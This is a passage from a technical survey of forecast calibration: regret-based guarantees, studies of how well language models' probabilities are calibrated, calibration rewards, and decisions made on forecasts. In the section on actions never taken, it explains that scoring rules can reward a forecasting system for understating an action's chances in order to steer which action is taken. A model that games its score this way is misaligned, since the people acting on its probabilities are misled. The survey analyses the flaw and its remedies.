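A forecaster who aims to serve users can try to limit their regret directly, since a good Brier score is not enough to ensure low regret. In an example from Kleinberg and colleagues, it rains on half the days, and a forecaster who always says 0 or 100 per cent is right 80 per cent of the time. The Brier score, which is the average squared error of the stated chance of rain, is 0.20, better than the 0.25 from always saying 50 per cent. A bettor who bets on rain wins 0.9 if it rains and loses 0.1 if it stays dry, while a bet on dry weather wins 0.1 if it stays dry and loses 0.9 if it rains. Following the forecasts earns an average of 0.3 a day, but betting on rain every day earns 0.4.

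Kleinberg and colleagues therefore define the U-calibration error as the largest external regret of any user with utilities between −1 and 1. Every user's loss from following the forecasts is a proper score, so the U-calibration error is also the largest regret under any bounded proper score, measured against forecasting the overall frequencies every day.

Each day, their method for several outcomes adds a random whole number between 0 and √T to the number of times each outcome has occurred so far, then forecasts the resulting shares. On day 101 of T = 1,000, counts of 60, 30 and 10 might become 65, 50 and 22, giving the forecast (0.47, 0.36, 0.16). Without the noise, an opponent could predict which action looks best to a user and make that action fail.

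Over T rounds, the total regret is of order √T for two outcomes and at most of order L√T for L outcomes. Luo and Senapati (2024) proved in *Optimal Multiclass U-Calibration Error and Beyond* that the best possible rate is √(LT), which a similar method achieves. At that rate, reaching an average regret of 0.1 with ten outcomes takes about a thousand rounds, ignoring constants, compared with a hundred billion for the grid methods. For more than two outcomes, Kleinberg and colleagues' guarantee covers the expected regret of any user fixed in advance, but not that of a user chosen afterwards because the random draws happened to hurt them.

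A drawback of U-calibration is that it controls only external regret. The forecaster who says 30 per cent before dry days and 70 per cent before wet ones has zero U-calibration error, because both numbers are closer to the truth than the base rate of 50 per cent, but the umbrella client still loses twice as much as necessary.

Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, measure that kind of waste. Their calibration decision loss is the most that any user with payoffs between 0 and 1 would gain by replacing each forecast with the frequency observed after it. The umbrella client would gain 1 a day, or 0.1 after dividing the losses by 10 to fit the scale. As *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) explains, this loss is a swap regret in which the user may change the action separately for each forecast value. It is at least as large as the ordinary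 swap regret and is zero only for calibrated forecasts.

Hu and Wu's method for two outcomes reduces this loss to order log T/√T per round for all users at once, regardless of how many actions they have. Roth and Shi's earlier bound grew with the number of actions. No method can reduce the usual calibration error (ECE) that fast. The two measures can differ because small errors seldom change a decision. Suppose a forecaster uses 5, 15, …, 95 per cent equally often, and rain is always five percentage points more frequent than forecast. The ECE is 0.05. But a user with two actions switches between them at a single threshold, which falls in at most one of the ten gaps between forecast and actual frequency. The user loses at most 0.1 from that error, on a tenth of the days, or at most 0.01 on average.

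The user gives up accuracy of the probabilities themselves. Hu and Wu prove that the decision loss lies between the square of the ECE and twice the ECE, so a decision loss of 0.01 allows an ECE of up to 0.1.

| Guarantee | Regret it limits for every user | Two outcomes, error per round | Many outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full calibration | swap | between 1/T^0.457 and slightly less than 1/T^(1/3) | about L^(1/ε²) rounds are enough |
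| Calibration decision loss | swap | log T/√T | no comparably fast method |
| U-calibration | external | 1/√T | √(L/T) per round |

The fast rate for decision loss does not hold when there are many outcomes. Fishelson and colleagues derive their exponential lower bound from the swap regret of a user who follows the forecasts, so the bound applies to any method that guarantees low swap regret for every user. But according to Hegazy and colleagues, Roth and Shi's guarantees extend to more dimensions if users have a limited number of actions and change their choices gradually. If the users are known, decision calibration is enough, and *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (2025) bounds their swap regret by the decision calibration error times a factor that grows with the number of actions.

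Kleinberg and colleagues think swap regret matters most when someone with an interest in the user's action controls the outcome, as in a game, because that person can exploit a user who has low external regret but not low swap regret. For the weather, they see no obvious benefit in calibration beyond U-calibration. The umbrella example is a reason to doubt this, since calibrated forecasts would halve the client's losses even though nobody controls the weather.

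## What has been measured in language models

Many people now get probabilities from language models. These models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and usually samples the next one from those probabilities. "The model's probability" can mean any of four quantities. Suppose someone asks a model which of three diseases, A, B or C, a patient has.

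| Quantity | How to obtain it | Calibrated if |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token probability | read off the probabilities of the tokens "A", "B" and "C" where the answer should begin | options given 0.3 are right 30 per cent of the time |
| Frequency over repeated samples | ask the same question 50 times and count the answers | answers that make up 30 per cent of the samples are right 30 per cent of the time |
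| Stated probability | ask for a number and read it in the reply | answers given "30 per cent" are right 30 per cent of the time |
| Requested distribution | ask the model to pick at random with given probabilities, many times, and count | the counts match the request |

A model's token probabilities, stated confidence and answer frequencies can disagree. A model might give the token "A" a probability of 0.99, say that it is 80 per cent sure, and name disease A in only 60 per cent of its answers when it reasons first. When a user asks a model to pick at random from a specified distribution, the model's probabilities are not forecasts, because no single pick is right or wrong.

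The studies in this section use questions with known answers or with probabilities that can be computed exactly, so they do not test forecasts of future events with several outcomes. Most of the models tested are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, or older commercial models such as GPT-4.1, so the results may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026.

### Lettered answers

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. They labeled the options with letters, so that each answer was a single token and its probability was not split between different wordings. In this format the largest models were well calibrated. Calibration improved with model size and with solved examples in the prompt, but replacing one option with "none of the above" worsened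 both calibration and accuracy.

Their plots pool the probabilities of all the options, so a question with four options contributes four data points, but their expected calibration error (ECE) uses only the most likely option, to match other papers. The plot in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) also pools all four options, whereas *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) plots only the probability of the selected answer. In the medical paper, answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93 per cent of the time. Answers to which GPT-3.5 gave a similar probability were right 55 per cent of the time.

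Pooling the options checks the lower-ranked answers, which a plot of top answers leaves out, but it is a weaker test than classwise calibration because errors on different options can cancel. For example, if options A and D are each assigned a probability of 0.3 equally often, and A is right 20 per cent of those times and D 40 per cent, the pooled result looks calibrated.

Pooling also makes the same mistakes look smaller. Suppose a model always gives its top answer 0.97 and the other three options 0.01 each, and the top answer is right 85 per cent of the time. The top answer's calibration error is 0.12. The other options are each right 5 per cent of the time on average, so their error is 0.04, and the pooled error is ¼ × 0.12 + ¾ × 0.04 = 0.06. An error pooled over four options is therefore not directly comparable with one for the top answer alone.

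### What post-training changes

A base model is trained only to predict text. In post-training, developers train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people or automatic graders prefer. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained on human preferences looked miscalibrated, but adjusting its temperature largely fixed this on several tests.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separates the effect of this training from that of the chat template, the formatting that marks text as the user's or the model's. It uses MMLU, a large set of four-option exam questions.

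| Model | ECE, base | ECE, instruction-tuned | ECE, tuned, with chat template | Accuracy, tuned, with chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 79% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 73% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 83% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 58% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 74% |

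On average, tuning raised the error by 13 percentage points and the template by almost 3 more.

The paper describes these calibration errors as pooled over all four options, but the figures look like errors for the top answer alone. With the template, Gemma 3 4B was wrong 42 per cent of the time. If it had been certain of every answer, its calibration error would have been 0.42 for the top answer and 0.21 pooled over all four options. The figure in the table is almost exactly 0.42.

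Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) found in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* that many instruction-tuned models put nearly all the probability on one answer letter, whether or not it was right, so the probability no longer helped to separate good answers from bad. Mistral's instruction-tuned models were an exception. Among models trained to reason at length before answering, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral also put nearly all the probability on one letter, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 kept their probabilities spread out and were about as well calibrated as their base models, or better. The developers' training methods probably explain these differences, but Müller and colleagues did not have the details to confirm it.

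Miscalibrated probabilities can still help rank answers. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* examined the top answers of 15 chat models. Among models that did well on the questions, wrong answers tended to have lower probabilities than right ones.

### The whole vocabulary

Multiple-choice questions with lettered answers involve only a handful of the tokens in a model's vocabulary, which usually has tens of thousands. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo tested the next-token probabilities of 45 public models on ordinary web text in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (November 2026). They recalibrated each model's probabilities and measured how much the log loss fell on other texts.

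One of their corrections changes the top token's probability from p to g(p), using a curve with two adjustable numbers. The probability of every other token y becomes

q′(y) = q(y) × (1 − g(p)) / (1 − p).

If the forecast is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the correction lowers 0.6 to 0.5, the other two probabilities rise to 0.375 and 0.125. The corrected forecast still gives the second token three times the probability of the third, even if the third is more common. This correction can therefore reveal errors in the top token's probability but not in the relative odds of the other tokens.

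The study also tested corrections to the full distribution, including vector scaling, which gives every token its own multiplier and constant. The table shows some of the gains, in thousandths of a bit per byte of text.

| Model | Top token's probability corrected | Vector scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.107 | 3.614 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.310 | 0.784 |
| Delphi 447M | 0.133 | 2.972 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.007 | 0.124 |
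| Qwen3 30B | 0.031 | 0.192 |

For the smallest models, the error measured with vector scaling was 20 or 30 times the error measured by checking only the top token. Some of that extra error was still in top-ranked tokens, because vector scaling can also correct a model that is overconfident when one particular token ranks first and underconfident when another does. Vector scaling was also fitted on more text, but that matters little, since temperature scaling barely improved with the same extra text.

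All these gains are small. Even Pythia 70M's gain is only a third of one per cent of its total loss, which is about 1.09 bits per byte. The top token's ECE was between 0.4 and 1.7 percentage points for the Pythia and Qwen models. But, as with the method in *V-ECE*, the gain is only a lower bound on the calibration error. Each correction of the full distribution was fitted to just 140 texts, in which most tokens of a large vocabulary rarely or never appear, so it could have missed larger errors in the probabilities of rare tokens.

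### Grouping answers by meaning

Calibrated tokens are not enough for someone who wants to know whether an answer is right. A model asked for the capital of France can reply "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", and the probability of the answer is spread over all such sentences. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, from November 2025, Nakkiran and colleagues add these probabilities together. If B(z) is the short answer that a reply z amounts to, the probability of answer k to question x is

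π(k) = Σ p(z | x), with the sum over all replies z for which B(z) = k.

A model has too many possible replies to list, so the researchers sample 50 replies to each question. Another language model, or a simple text search for numerical answers, reduces each reply to its short answer. If 35 replies give Paris, 10 give Rome and 5 give Berlin, the forecast vector is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The main form of semantic calibration they test is confidence calibration, which means that when the most common answer makes up 70 per cent of the replies, for example, it is right 70 per cent of the time. With 50 samples, a share of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.06.

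Nobody trains a base model to make these shares match its accuracy. The explanation that Nakkiran and colleagues propose starts from the log loss, which base models do learn to minimise. Take all questions on which the top answer has a share q, and suppose it is right a fraction a of the time. Now multiply the probability of every reply in the top group by e^t and rescale so that the total is one. The average log loss changes by

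ln(1 − q + q e^t) − t a.

The expected loss is lowest when the factor e^t equals a(1 − q) / (q(1 − a)), where q is the model's confidence in its top answer and a is its accuracy. This factor is 1 only if a = q, so reweighting can lower the loss exactly when the model is miscalibrated. If q is 0.7 and a is 0.6, the best factor is 0.64, which lowers the confidence to 0.6 and reduces the loss by 0.023 per question. By their theorem, a model is confidence calibrated exactly when no such reweighting, with a factor that depends on the confidence, would lower its loss.

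The argument also assumes that training leaves no easy improvements unused. Whether this improvement is easy depends on the question, because the model has to carry it out one token at a time. Let g be the chance, given the reply so far and a possible next token, that the reply will end up in the top group. The reweighting multiplies that token's probability by 1 + (e^t − 1)g, before rescaling. If e^t is 0.64, the probability of a first token is multiplied by 0.64 if the token always leads to Paris, by 0.82 if it leads there half the time, and by 1 if it rules Paris out. To do this, the model must have a good estimate of g before it has written anything.

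That is plausible for a question about the capital of France but not for a long calculation. The theory therefore predicts calibration for base models that answer directly, but makes no such prediction for models that reason step by step or for post-training that does not use log loss. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this in over 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two data sets of trivia and factual questions, one of grade-school mathematics and one mostly of competition mathematics.

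| Model and style of reply | Calibration predicted? | Result for the top answer |
|---|---|---|
| Base, a word or phrase | yes | nearly always well calibrated |
| Base, a full sentence | yes | nearly always well calibrated |
| Base, step by step | no | underconfident in mathematics |
| Instruction-tuned, a word, phrase or sentence | no | often overconfident |
| Instruction-tuned, step by step | no | underconfident in grade-school mathematics, overconfident in harder mathematics |

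The underconfidence arises because the most common answer to an easy problem is almost always right, even when many replies are wrong. If 60 per cent of replies agree on an answer, and such answers are right 98 per cent of the time, a confidence of 60 per cent is 38 points too low.

Three versions of the same Mistral model help separate the effects of different kinds of post-training. The base model and a version trained on example replies, also with log loss, were better calibrated than a version that was additionally trained on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. In another test, Nakkiran and colleagues gave base models extra training to predict their own distribution of answers from the question alone. The models learned this easily in the same settings where they were well calibrated, as the theory requires.

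Base models that answered directly were calibrated at every size, even below a billion parameters, whereas Kadavath and colleagues found better calibration in larger models. The two results concern different quantities, because Kadavath and colleagues measured the probabilities of answer letters. A small model may have trouble linking an answer to its letter, which it doesn't have to do when it writes the answer out.

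The calibration of lower-ranked answers remains untested. If Rome had a share of 0.2 and Berlin 0.1, but Berlin were right more often, the results in the table would be the same. The theory does cover lower-ranked answers. If the factor can differ for each answer and depend on the whole vector, the same argument gives full-distribution calibration, and Nakkiran and colleagues prove a general version for any kind of weighted calibration. But the model must then predict how likely it is to give each answer, which is harder than predicting this for one. The same samples could be used to check the second- and third-ranked answers. Top-label calibration would be much harder to check, because few questions in a trivia set share any given answer, such as Paris.

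### Agreement in long scientific answers

Müller and colleagues applied a similar method to long answers that instruction-tuned and reasoning models gave to science and mathematics questions. Across both experiments, they collected 685,000 responses from up to 20 models. They compared four measures of confidence for long answers and found that only agreement between repeated answers was well calibrated. This seems to contradict the finding that post-training and step-by-step reasoning spoil calibration.

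Part of the difference is in what they measured. For multiple-choice questions, the model judged each option right or wrong on its own, ten times. If nine of the ten responses reject an option, the verdict "wrong" has a confidence of 0.9. This tests the confidence of a yes-or-no verdict, and the verdicts on four options do not have to form a forecast vector, whose probabilities sum to 1.

Their main summary is also a correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, which can be perfect even when the confidences are miscalibrated. If answers with confidences of 60, 70, 80 and 90 per cent are right 40, 50, 60 and 70 per cent of the time, the correlation is 1 but every confidence is 20 points too high. Their calibration plots and ECE figures are better evidence of calibration.

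### Probabilities stated in words

Users of a chat service usually see only its text, so the simplest way to get a probability is to ask the model for a number. In tests by Müller and colleagues, instruction-tuned models repeatedly gave a few high numbers that were unrelated to accuracy. The gpt-oss models did somewhat better on hard questions.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues prompted models for their confidence in each of the four MMLU options separately, so the measured errors cover all the options. For Gemma 3 4B with the chat template, the error of the stated percentages was 0.71. If the four percentages had always added up to 100, the average error could not have exceeded 0.5, so they must often have added up to far more than 100. A model that gave 95 per cent for every option would have an error of 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70.

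The percentage the model stated averaged 18 points higher when the prompt presented an answer as the model's own than when the same answer came from the user. Moving the answer into the user's message reduced the calibration error by about the same amount.

Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, instead prompted models for the whole distribution, a list of all possible answers with probabilities that add up to one. For open-ended questions, the distribution also includes a "none of the above" entry for any answer not listed. The table compares the resulting ECE with that of two other prompts, one for a single answer and its confidence and one for the two best answers and their probabilities.

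| Model | Questions | One answer | Two answers | Whole distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | multiple-choice | 0.263 | 0.178 | 0.136 |
| GPT-4.1 | open-ended | 0.277 | 0.186 | 0.100 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | multiple-choice | 0.241 | 0.195 | 0.143 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | open-ended | 0.285 | 0.242 | 0.094 |
| Qwen3 30B | multiple-choice | 0.313 | 0.302 | 0.171 |
| Qwen3 30B | open-ended | 0.519 | 0.477 | 0.274 |
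| Qwen3 4B | multiple-choice | 0.425 | 0.393 | 0.202 |
| Qwen3 4B | open-ended | 0.630 | 0.570 | 0.331 |

The model states a probability for every answer, but this ECE uses only the highest. The results show that listing alternatives makes the confidence in the top answer better calibrated, but not whether the probabilities of the alternatives are calibrated.

Both parts of the instruction reduced error. Without "none of the above", the error on open-ended questions rose from 0.331 to 0.501 for Qwen3 4B and from 0.100 to 0.126 for GPT-4.1. Without the requirement that the probabilities add up to one, GPT-4.1's error on multiple-choice questions rose from 0.136 to 0.223.

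The method did badly on olympiad mathematics, where a model that has worked out one answer seldom has plausible alternatives to list. Qwen3 4B solved 73 per cent of the problems when asked for one answer and a confidence, but 67 per cent, with worse calibration, when asked for a distribution. Further training removed most of the disadvantage.

### Rewarding honest confidence

That further training was reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many replies and learns to produce those that earn a high reward. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the stated confidence makes no difference to it. Wang and colleagues build on an earlier calibration reward,

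reward = y − (q − y)²,

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if not, and q is the stated confidence. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest at q = p, where it equals p². An answer with a 60 per cent chance then earns 0.36 on average and one with a 30 per cent chance earns 0.09, so the model does best by naming the likeliest answer and being honest about it.

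Wang and colleagues apply this to the top answer and give a reward of −1 if the listed probabilities do not add up to one. After training, Qwen3 4B's error on open-ended questions was 0.093 with the whole distribution and 0.254 with a single confidence. The reward still does not depend on how the model divides the remaining probability among the other answers. If the model states (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the true probabilities are (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), swapping its last two numbers would make the distribution correct but leave the reward unchanged.

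Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, reward the other entries too. Their model gives K different answers with confidences q_1 to q_K, and y_i records whether answer i is right:

reward = Σ y_i − (1/K) Σ (q_i − y_i)².

The same swap would now raise the expected reward by (0.04 + 0.04)/3, or about 0.027. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with K = 3 on three tasks. The medical task is to name conditions that appear on a list of plausible diagnoses, so several answers can be right. Each trivia question has one right answer, but they removed some of the paragraphs needed to find it. The third task is to write short programs.

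| Task | Training | Top answer's ECE | ECE of all three answers | ECE of the set | Top answer's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | one answer, correctness only | 0.34 | – | – | 0.35 |
| Medical | one answer, calibration reward | 0.02 | – | – | 0.24 |
| Medical | three answers, correctness only | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Medical | three answers, calibration reward | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
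| Trivia | one answer, correctness only | 0.48 | – | – | 0.38 |
| Trivia | one answer, calibration reward | 0.13 | – | – | 0.16 |
| Trivia | three answers, correctness only | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Trivia | three answers, calibration reward | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Programs | one answer, correctness only | 0.56 | – | – | 0.55 |
| Programs | one answer, calibration reward | 0.53 | – | – | 0.53 |
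| Programs | three answers, correctness only | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Programs | three answers, calibration reward | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.38 |

The fourth column pools the three answers by confidence, regardless of rank or content, so it is a much weaker test than checking the full vector. The set's ECE compares the stated chance that at least one answer is right with how often that happens. For trivia, the stated chance is the sum of the three confidences. For the other tasks it is 1 − (1 − q_1)(1 − q_2)(1 − q_3), which assumes the answers are independent. Three programs for the same problem may well fail together, so some of the set's error on that task could come from this assumption.

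On the medical task, the calibration reward calibrated the model's confidence in all three answers almost perfectly. But listing three answers made the first one less accurate. It was right 43 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for the model trained to give one answer with a confidence.

On trivia, the model rewarded for three answers was right slightly more often with its top answer than the model rewarded for one (19 per cent of the time compared with 17), but its confidence in that answer was less well calibrated. Puri and colleagues found that the model tended to make its three confidences add up to one, even though the right answer was among the three less than 30 per cent of the time. A calibrated model would usually have left most of the probability unassigned, which the format allowed. Not every set can have added up to one, since the error would then have been above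 0.7. Training could in principle have corrected the tendency, but the model rarely produced other totals. Wang and colleagues' "none of the above" entry lets a model assign the missing probability explicitly, and may make it less likely that the confidences in the named answers add up to one.

### Known distributions

Dice, card and similar puzzles have a known exact probability for every outcome, so a tester can check all of a model's probabilities on each question without pooling results across questions. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) wrote 96 such questions in *Intern-Decision* for models that choose from a list of options and return a probability for each. The questions cover 48 settings, each with the options in two orders.

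In one of them, a prize is behind one of three doors and the player picks a door. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with nothing behind it. The prize is behind the player's door with probability 1/3 and behind the remaining door with probability 2/3. The last column shows how much each forecast's expected Brier score exceeds the best possible one.

| Forecast | Player's door | Other door | Excess Brier score |
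|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0 |
| Jev, a commercial model | 0.180 | 0.820 | 0.047 |
| Intern-Decision 4B | 0.349 | 0.651 | 0.0005 |
| The same, after temperature scaling | 0.422 | 0.578 | 0.016 |

All the forecasts have the right top answer, so an accuracy test would not distinguish them. Temperature scaling made this forecast worse, but over all 96 cases it improved the expected Brier score from 0.628 to 0.550 and the ECE from 0.213 to 0.089. Jev had an expected Brier score of 0.595 and an ECE of 0.130. The Brier score covers every outcome, while the ECE covers only the confidence, which Jev reports separately from its probabilities.

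Scoring a model on puzzles with the Brier score is a stricter test than checking full-distribution calibration, because the score also penalises grouping loss. This loss occurs, for example, when a model gives different puzzles the same probabilities and is right only on average. But the puzzles include the rules, so a good score may reflect skill at arithmetic more than the judgement needed for a diagnosis.

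A model may be unable to sample from a distribution even when the prompt states it. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, asked 12 models for one random number from a stated distribution and repeated each request 1,000 times. They sorted the numbers and measured their average distance from the corresponding quantiles of the requested distribution. This checks the whole distribution for each request, but it tests how well a model follows an instruction and involves no uncertainty about the world.

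They then trained the models on such requests in two ways. In the first, they specified the right probability for every next token. For example, if a model should pick 7, 10 or 12 with equal chances and writes one digit at a time, the first digit should be 1 with probability 2/3 and 7 with probability 1/3, and after a 1 the next digit should be 0 or 2 with equal chances. In the second, they trained the models on numbers drawn from the distribution.

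Both versions reduced the typical error by a factor of two to four, including on kinds of distribution that were not in the training data. The models also gave more varied replies when asked for a random city or animal, but some became worse at arithmetic.

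## When a system acts on its own probabilities

A self-driving car acts on its forecasts with no person to question them. In the earlier camera example from Vaicenavicius and colleagues, two forecasts each give "no creature" a probability of 0.9 and differ only in whether the remaining 0.1 goes to "person" or "animal". Suppose driving on has a loss of 100 if a person is in the way and 5 if an animal is, while braking always has a loss of 2.

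| Forecast (no creature, person, animal) | Expected loss from driving on | Expected loss from braking | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1, 0) | 10 | 2 | brake |
| (0.9, 0, 0.1) | 0.5 | 2 | drive on |

Suppose each forecast is correct for half of all images, and a faulty model swaps the two. Its top answer is always "no creature", with confidence 0.9, and it is right 90 per cent of the time, so it passes every test that uses only the top answer and its confidence. But the car now brakes when there is a one-in-ten chance of hitting an animal and drives on when there is the same chance of hitting a person. Its average loss is (2 + 10)/2 = 6, compared with 1.25 for the correct model and 2 for a car that always brakes. The loss calculated from the faulty forecasts is also 1.25, so it does not reveal the error.

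The car doesn't always need the other two probabilities. If the probability of "no creature" is h, the expected loss from driving on is between 5(1 − h) and 100(1 − h). When h is above 0.98, even the upper limit is less than 2, the loss from braking, so driving on is better however the remaining probability is divided. When h is below 0.6, even the lower limit is more than 2, so braking is better. Between these values, the choice depends on how likely the creature is to be a person.

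*Decision-Relevant Predictions* (2026) treats this as a question of which outcomes to distinguish. In its example, someone is deciding whether to install a software update. Merging "meets target" and "exceeds target" does not affect the choice, but merging "minor failure" and "major failure" does. For the car, merging "person" and "animal" into "creature" would be the same kind of mistake as merging the two failures.

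A calibration error of only 0.009 can accompany a tenfold error in a rare risk, as in the earlier rare-disease example. Suppose the model always gives "person" a probability of 0.001 and "no creature" 0.999, but a person appears in 1 per cent of the images. The expected loss from driving on is then 1, but the model's probabilities put it at 0.1. If slowing down has a loss of 0.5, the car drives on, and its expected loss is twice what it would be if it slowed down. The same error on "animal" would change the expected loss by only 0.045.

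### Choosing the best-looking action

Planners often compare forecasts for several actions and take the action with the best forecast. The chosen action's forecast can then be too optimistic on average, even if the forecasts for each action are perfectly calibrated. Suppose a delivery robot can take either of two routes. Each route's forecast chance of arriving on time is 0.4 or 0.6, and all four pairs of forecasts are equally common.

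| Route 1, forecast | Route 2, forecast | True chance on either route | Forecast for the chosen route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Average | | 0.50 | 0.55 |

When the forecast for route 1 is 0.6, the robot would arrive on time 70 per cent of the time in half of those cases and 50 per cent in the other half, an average of 60 per cent. Route 1's forecasts of 0.4 also match the average on-time rate, as do both forecasts for route 2. Since there are only two outcomes, each route's forecasts are fully calibrated. Yet the average forecast for the chosen route is 55 per cent, and the robot arrives on time 50 per cent of the time.

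This could happen if both routes depend on the same traffic and each forecast uses a different clue about it. A low forecast for one route is then a reason to lower the forecast for the other. A calibration check on route 1 doesn't use the forecast for route 2, but the robot's choice depends on both.

In this example, the robot loses nothing by choosing the route with the higher forecast, because the routes are equally good. It does lose if it also has a safe alternative worth 0.55 of a success. It then takes a route whenever either forecast is 0.6 and averages 0.5625, but it would average 0.5875 if it took a route only when both forecasts were 0.6. Forecasts that used both clues would be 0.7, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3, and would lead the robot to the better choice. A developer could detect the problem by comparing forecasts with results on the chosen routes alone.

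Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described a more general version of this effect. Take three options whose true values are all zero, and estimate each with an independent, normally distributed error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever chooses that option should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. The disappointment shrinks as the options become more different, though more slowly than the original article reported. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give these figures:

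| Difference between neighbouring true values | Chance of choosing the best option | Expected disappointment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

These estimates are unbiased, meaning that repeated estimates of one option average to its true value. Calibration is a different property, which requires that the options receiving the same estimate have true values that average to it. Suppose the true values also follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An option with an estimate of 2 is then worth 1 on average, because half of the estimate is luck. The highest of three estimates averages 1.20, but the chosen option is worth only 0.60 on average. Halving all the estimates calibrates them and removes the disappointment. Smith and Winkler recommend this kind of adjustment. Each estimate can be adjusted separately if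 the options are unrelated, but with related options, such as the two routes, the adjustment must use all the estimates together.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) applies this reasoning to systems in which a language model proposes changes and keeps the one that tests best. With fresh test data, the measured gain overstates the true gain by

(1 − h²) σ κ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the measured effects, h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and κ is the average maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are candidates. In the example above, this is ½ × 1.41 × 0.85 = 0.60. For a hundred candidates, κ is about 2.5 instead of 0.85.

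Accepting every change that seems to help introduces a further bias. If a change does one unit of harm and the test's error has a standard deviation of one unit, the change passes about 16 per cent of the time. When it passes, its measured improvement averages 0.53 units.

The same thing happens when a planner searches a learned model of its environment for the best policy, or rule for choosing actions. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that even a model that is very accurate on its training data can greatly overestimate the value of the policy that looks best. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that is actually better, and proves that this is essentially unavoidable in large sets of policies.

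### Actions never taken

The delivery robot records how long its chosen route took, but not how long the other would have taken. A system can therefore be calibrated on every action it takes and still choose the worse action every time. Suppose action A succeeds 50 per cent of the time and action B 10 per cent, but the model gives A a 5 per cent chance of success and B 10 per cent. The system always takes B, and its forecasts for B are correct. Because it never takes A, it gets no outcomes that could show the forecast for A is wrong.

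Proper scoring rules can even reward this error. If the forecaster honestly reports a 50 per cent chance for A, the decision-maker takes A and the expected log loss is 0.69. By understating A's chances, the forecaster gets the decision-maker to take B, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the expected loss falls to 0.33. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) explains that ordinary proper scores fail here because only the chosen action produces an outcome.

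One solution is to give every action some chance of being taken and divide each score by that chance. If φ_a is the probability of taking action a and S_a is the expected score of the forecast for it, the overall expected score is

Σ φ_a × (S_a / φ_a) = Σ S_a.

The probabilities φ_a cancel, so the forecaster can no longer gain by influencing the choice. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) uses such scores, which are strictly proper as long as no φ_a is zero. With the same weights, a calibration check can cover every action.

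To test its forecasts for actions it would normally reject, the system must sometimes take an action that looks worse. If it does so in 1 per cent of 10,000 decisions, it will observe about 100 outcomes, enough to estimate that action's success rate with a standard error of about five percentage points. This may be acceptable for delivery routes, but a car can't test its forecasts by occasionally driving on towards a pedestrian.

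*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) avoids random choices by having several forecasters compete for a score in which one forecaster's gain is another's loss. The decision-maker considers the most favourable forecast for each action and takes the best action. If one forecaster understates A, a rival can give the honest 50 per cent. The decision-maker then takes A, and the first forecaster's error lowers its score. But forecasts for untaken actions still do not affect the score, so forecasters have no positive incentive to get them right.

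Records from an earlier policy can also supply missing outcomes, provided that policy took similar actions. *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calibrates the weights used to estimate a new policy's value from such records. Calibration reduced the average error of the estimates for 11 of 12 combinations of data set and policy. The error fell by 81 per cent where many records were relevant to the new policy, but rose by 17 per cent where few were. For one estimator, the calibration error fell while the average error in the policy's value rose from 0.465 to 1.03.

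### Forecasts that change the outcome

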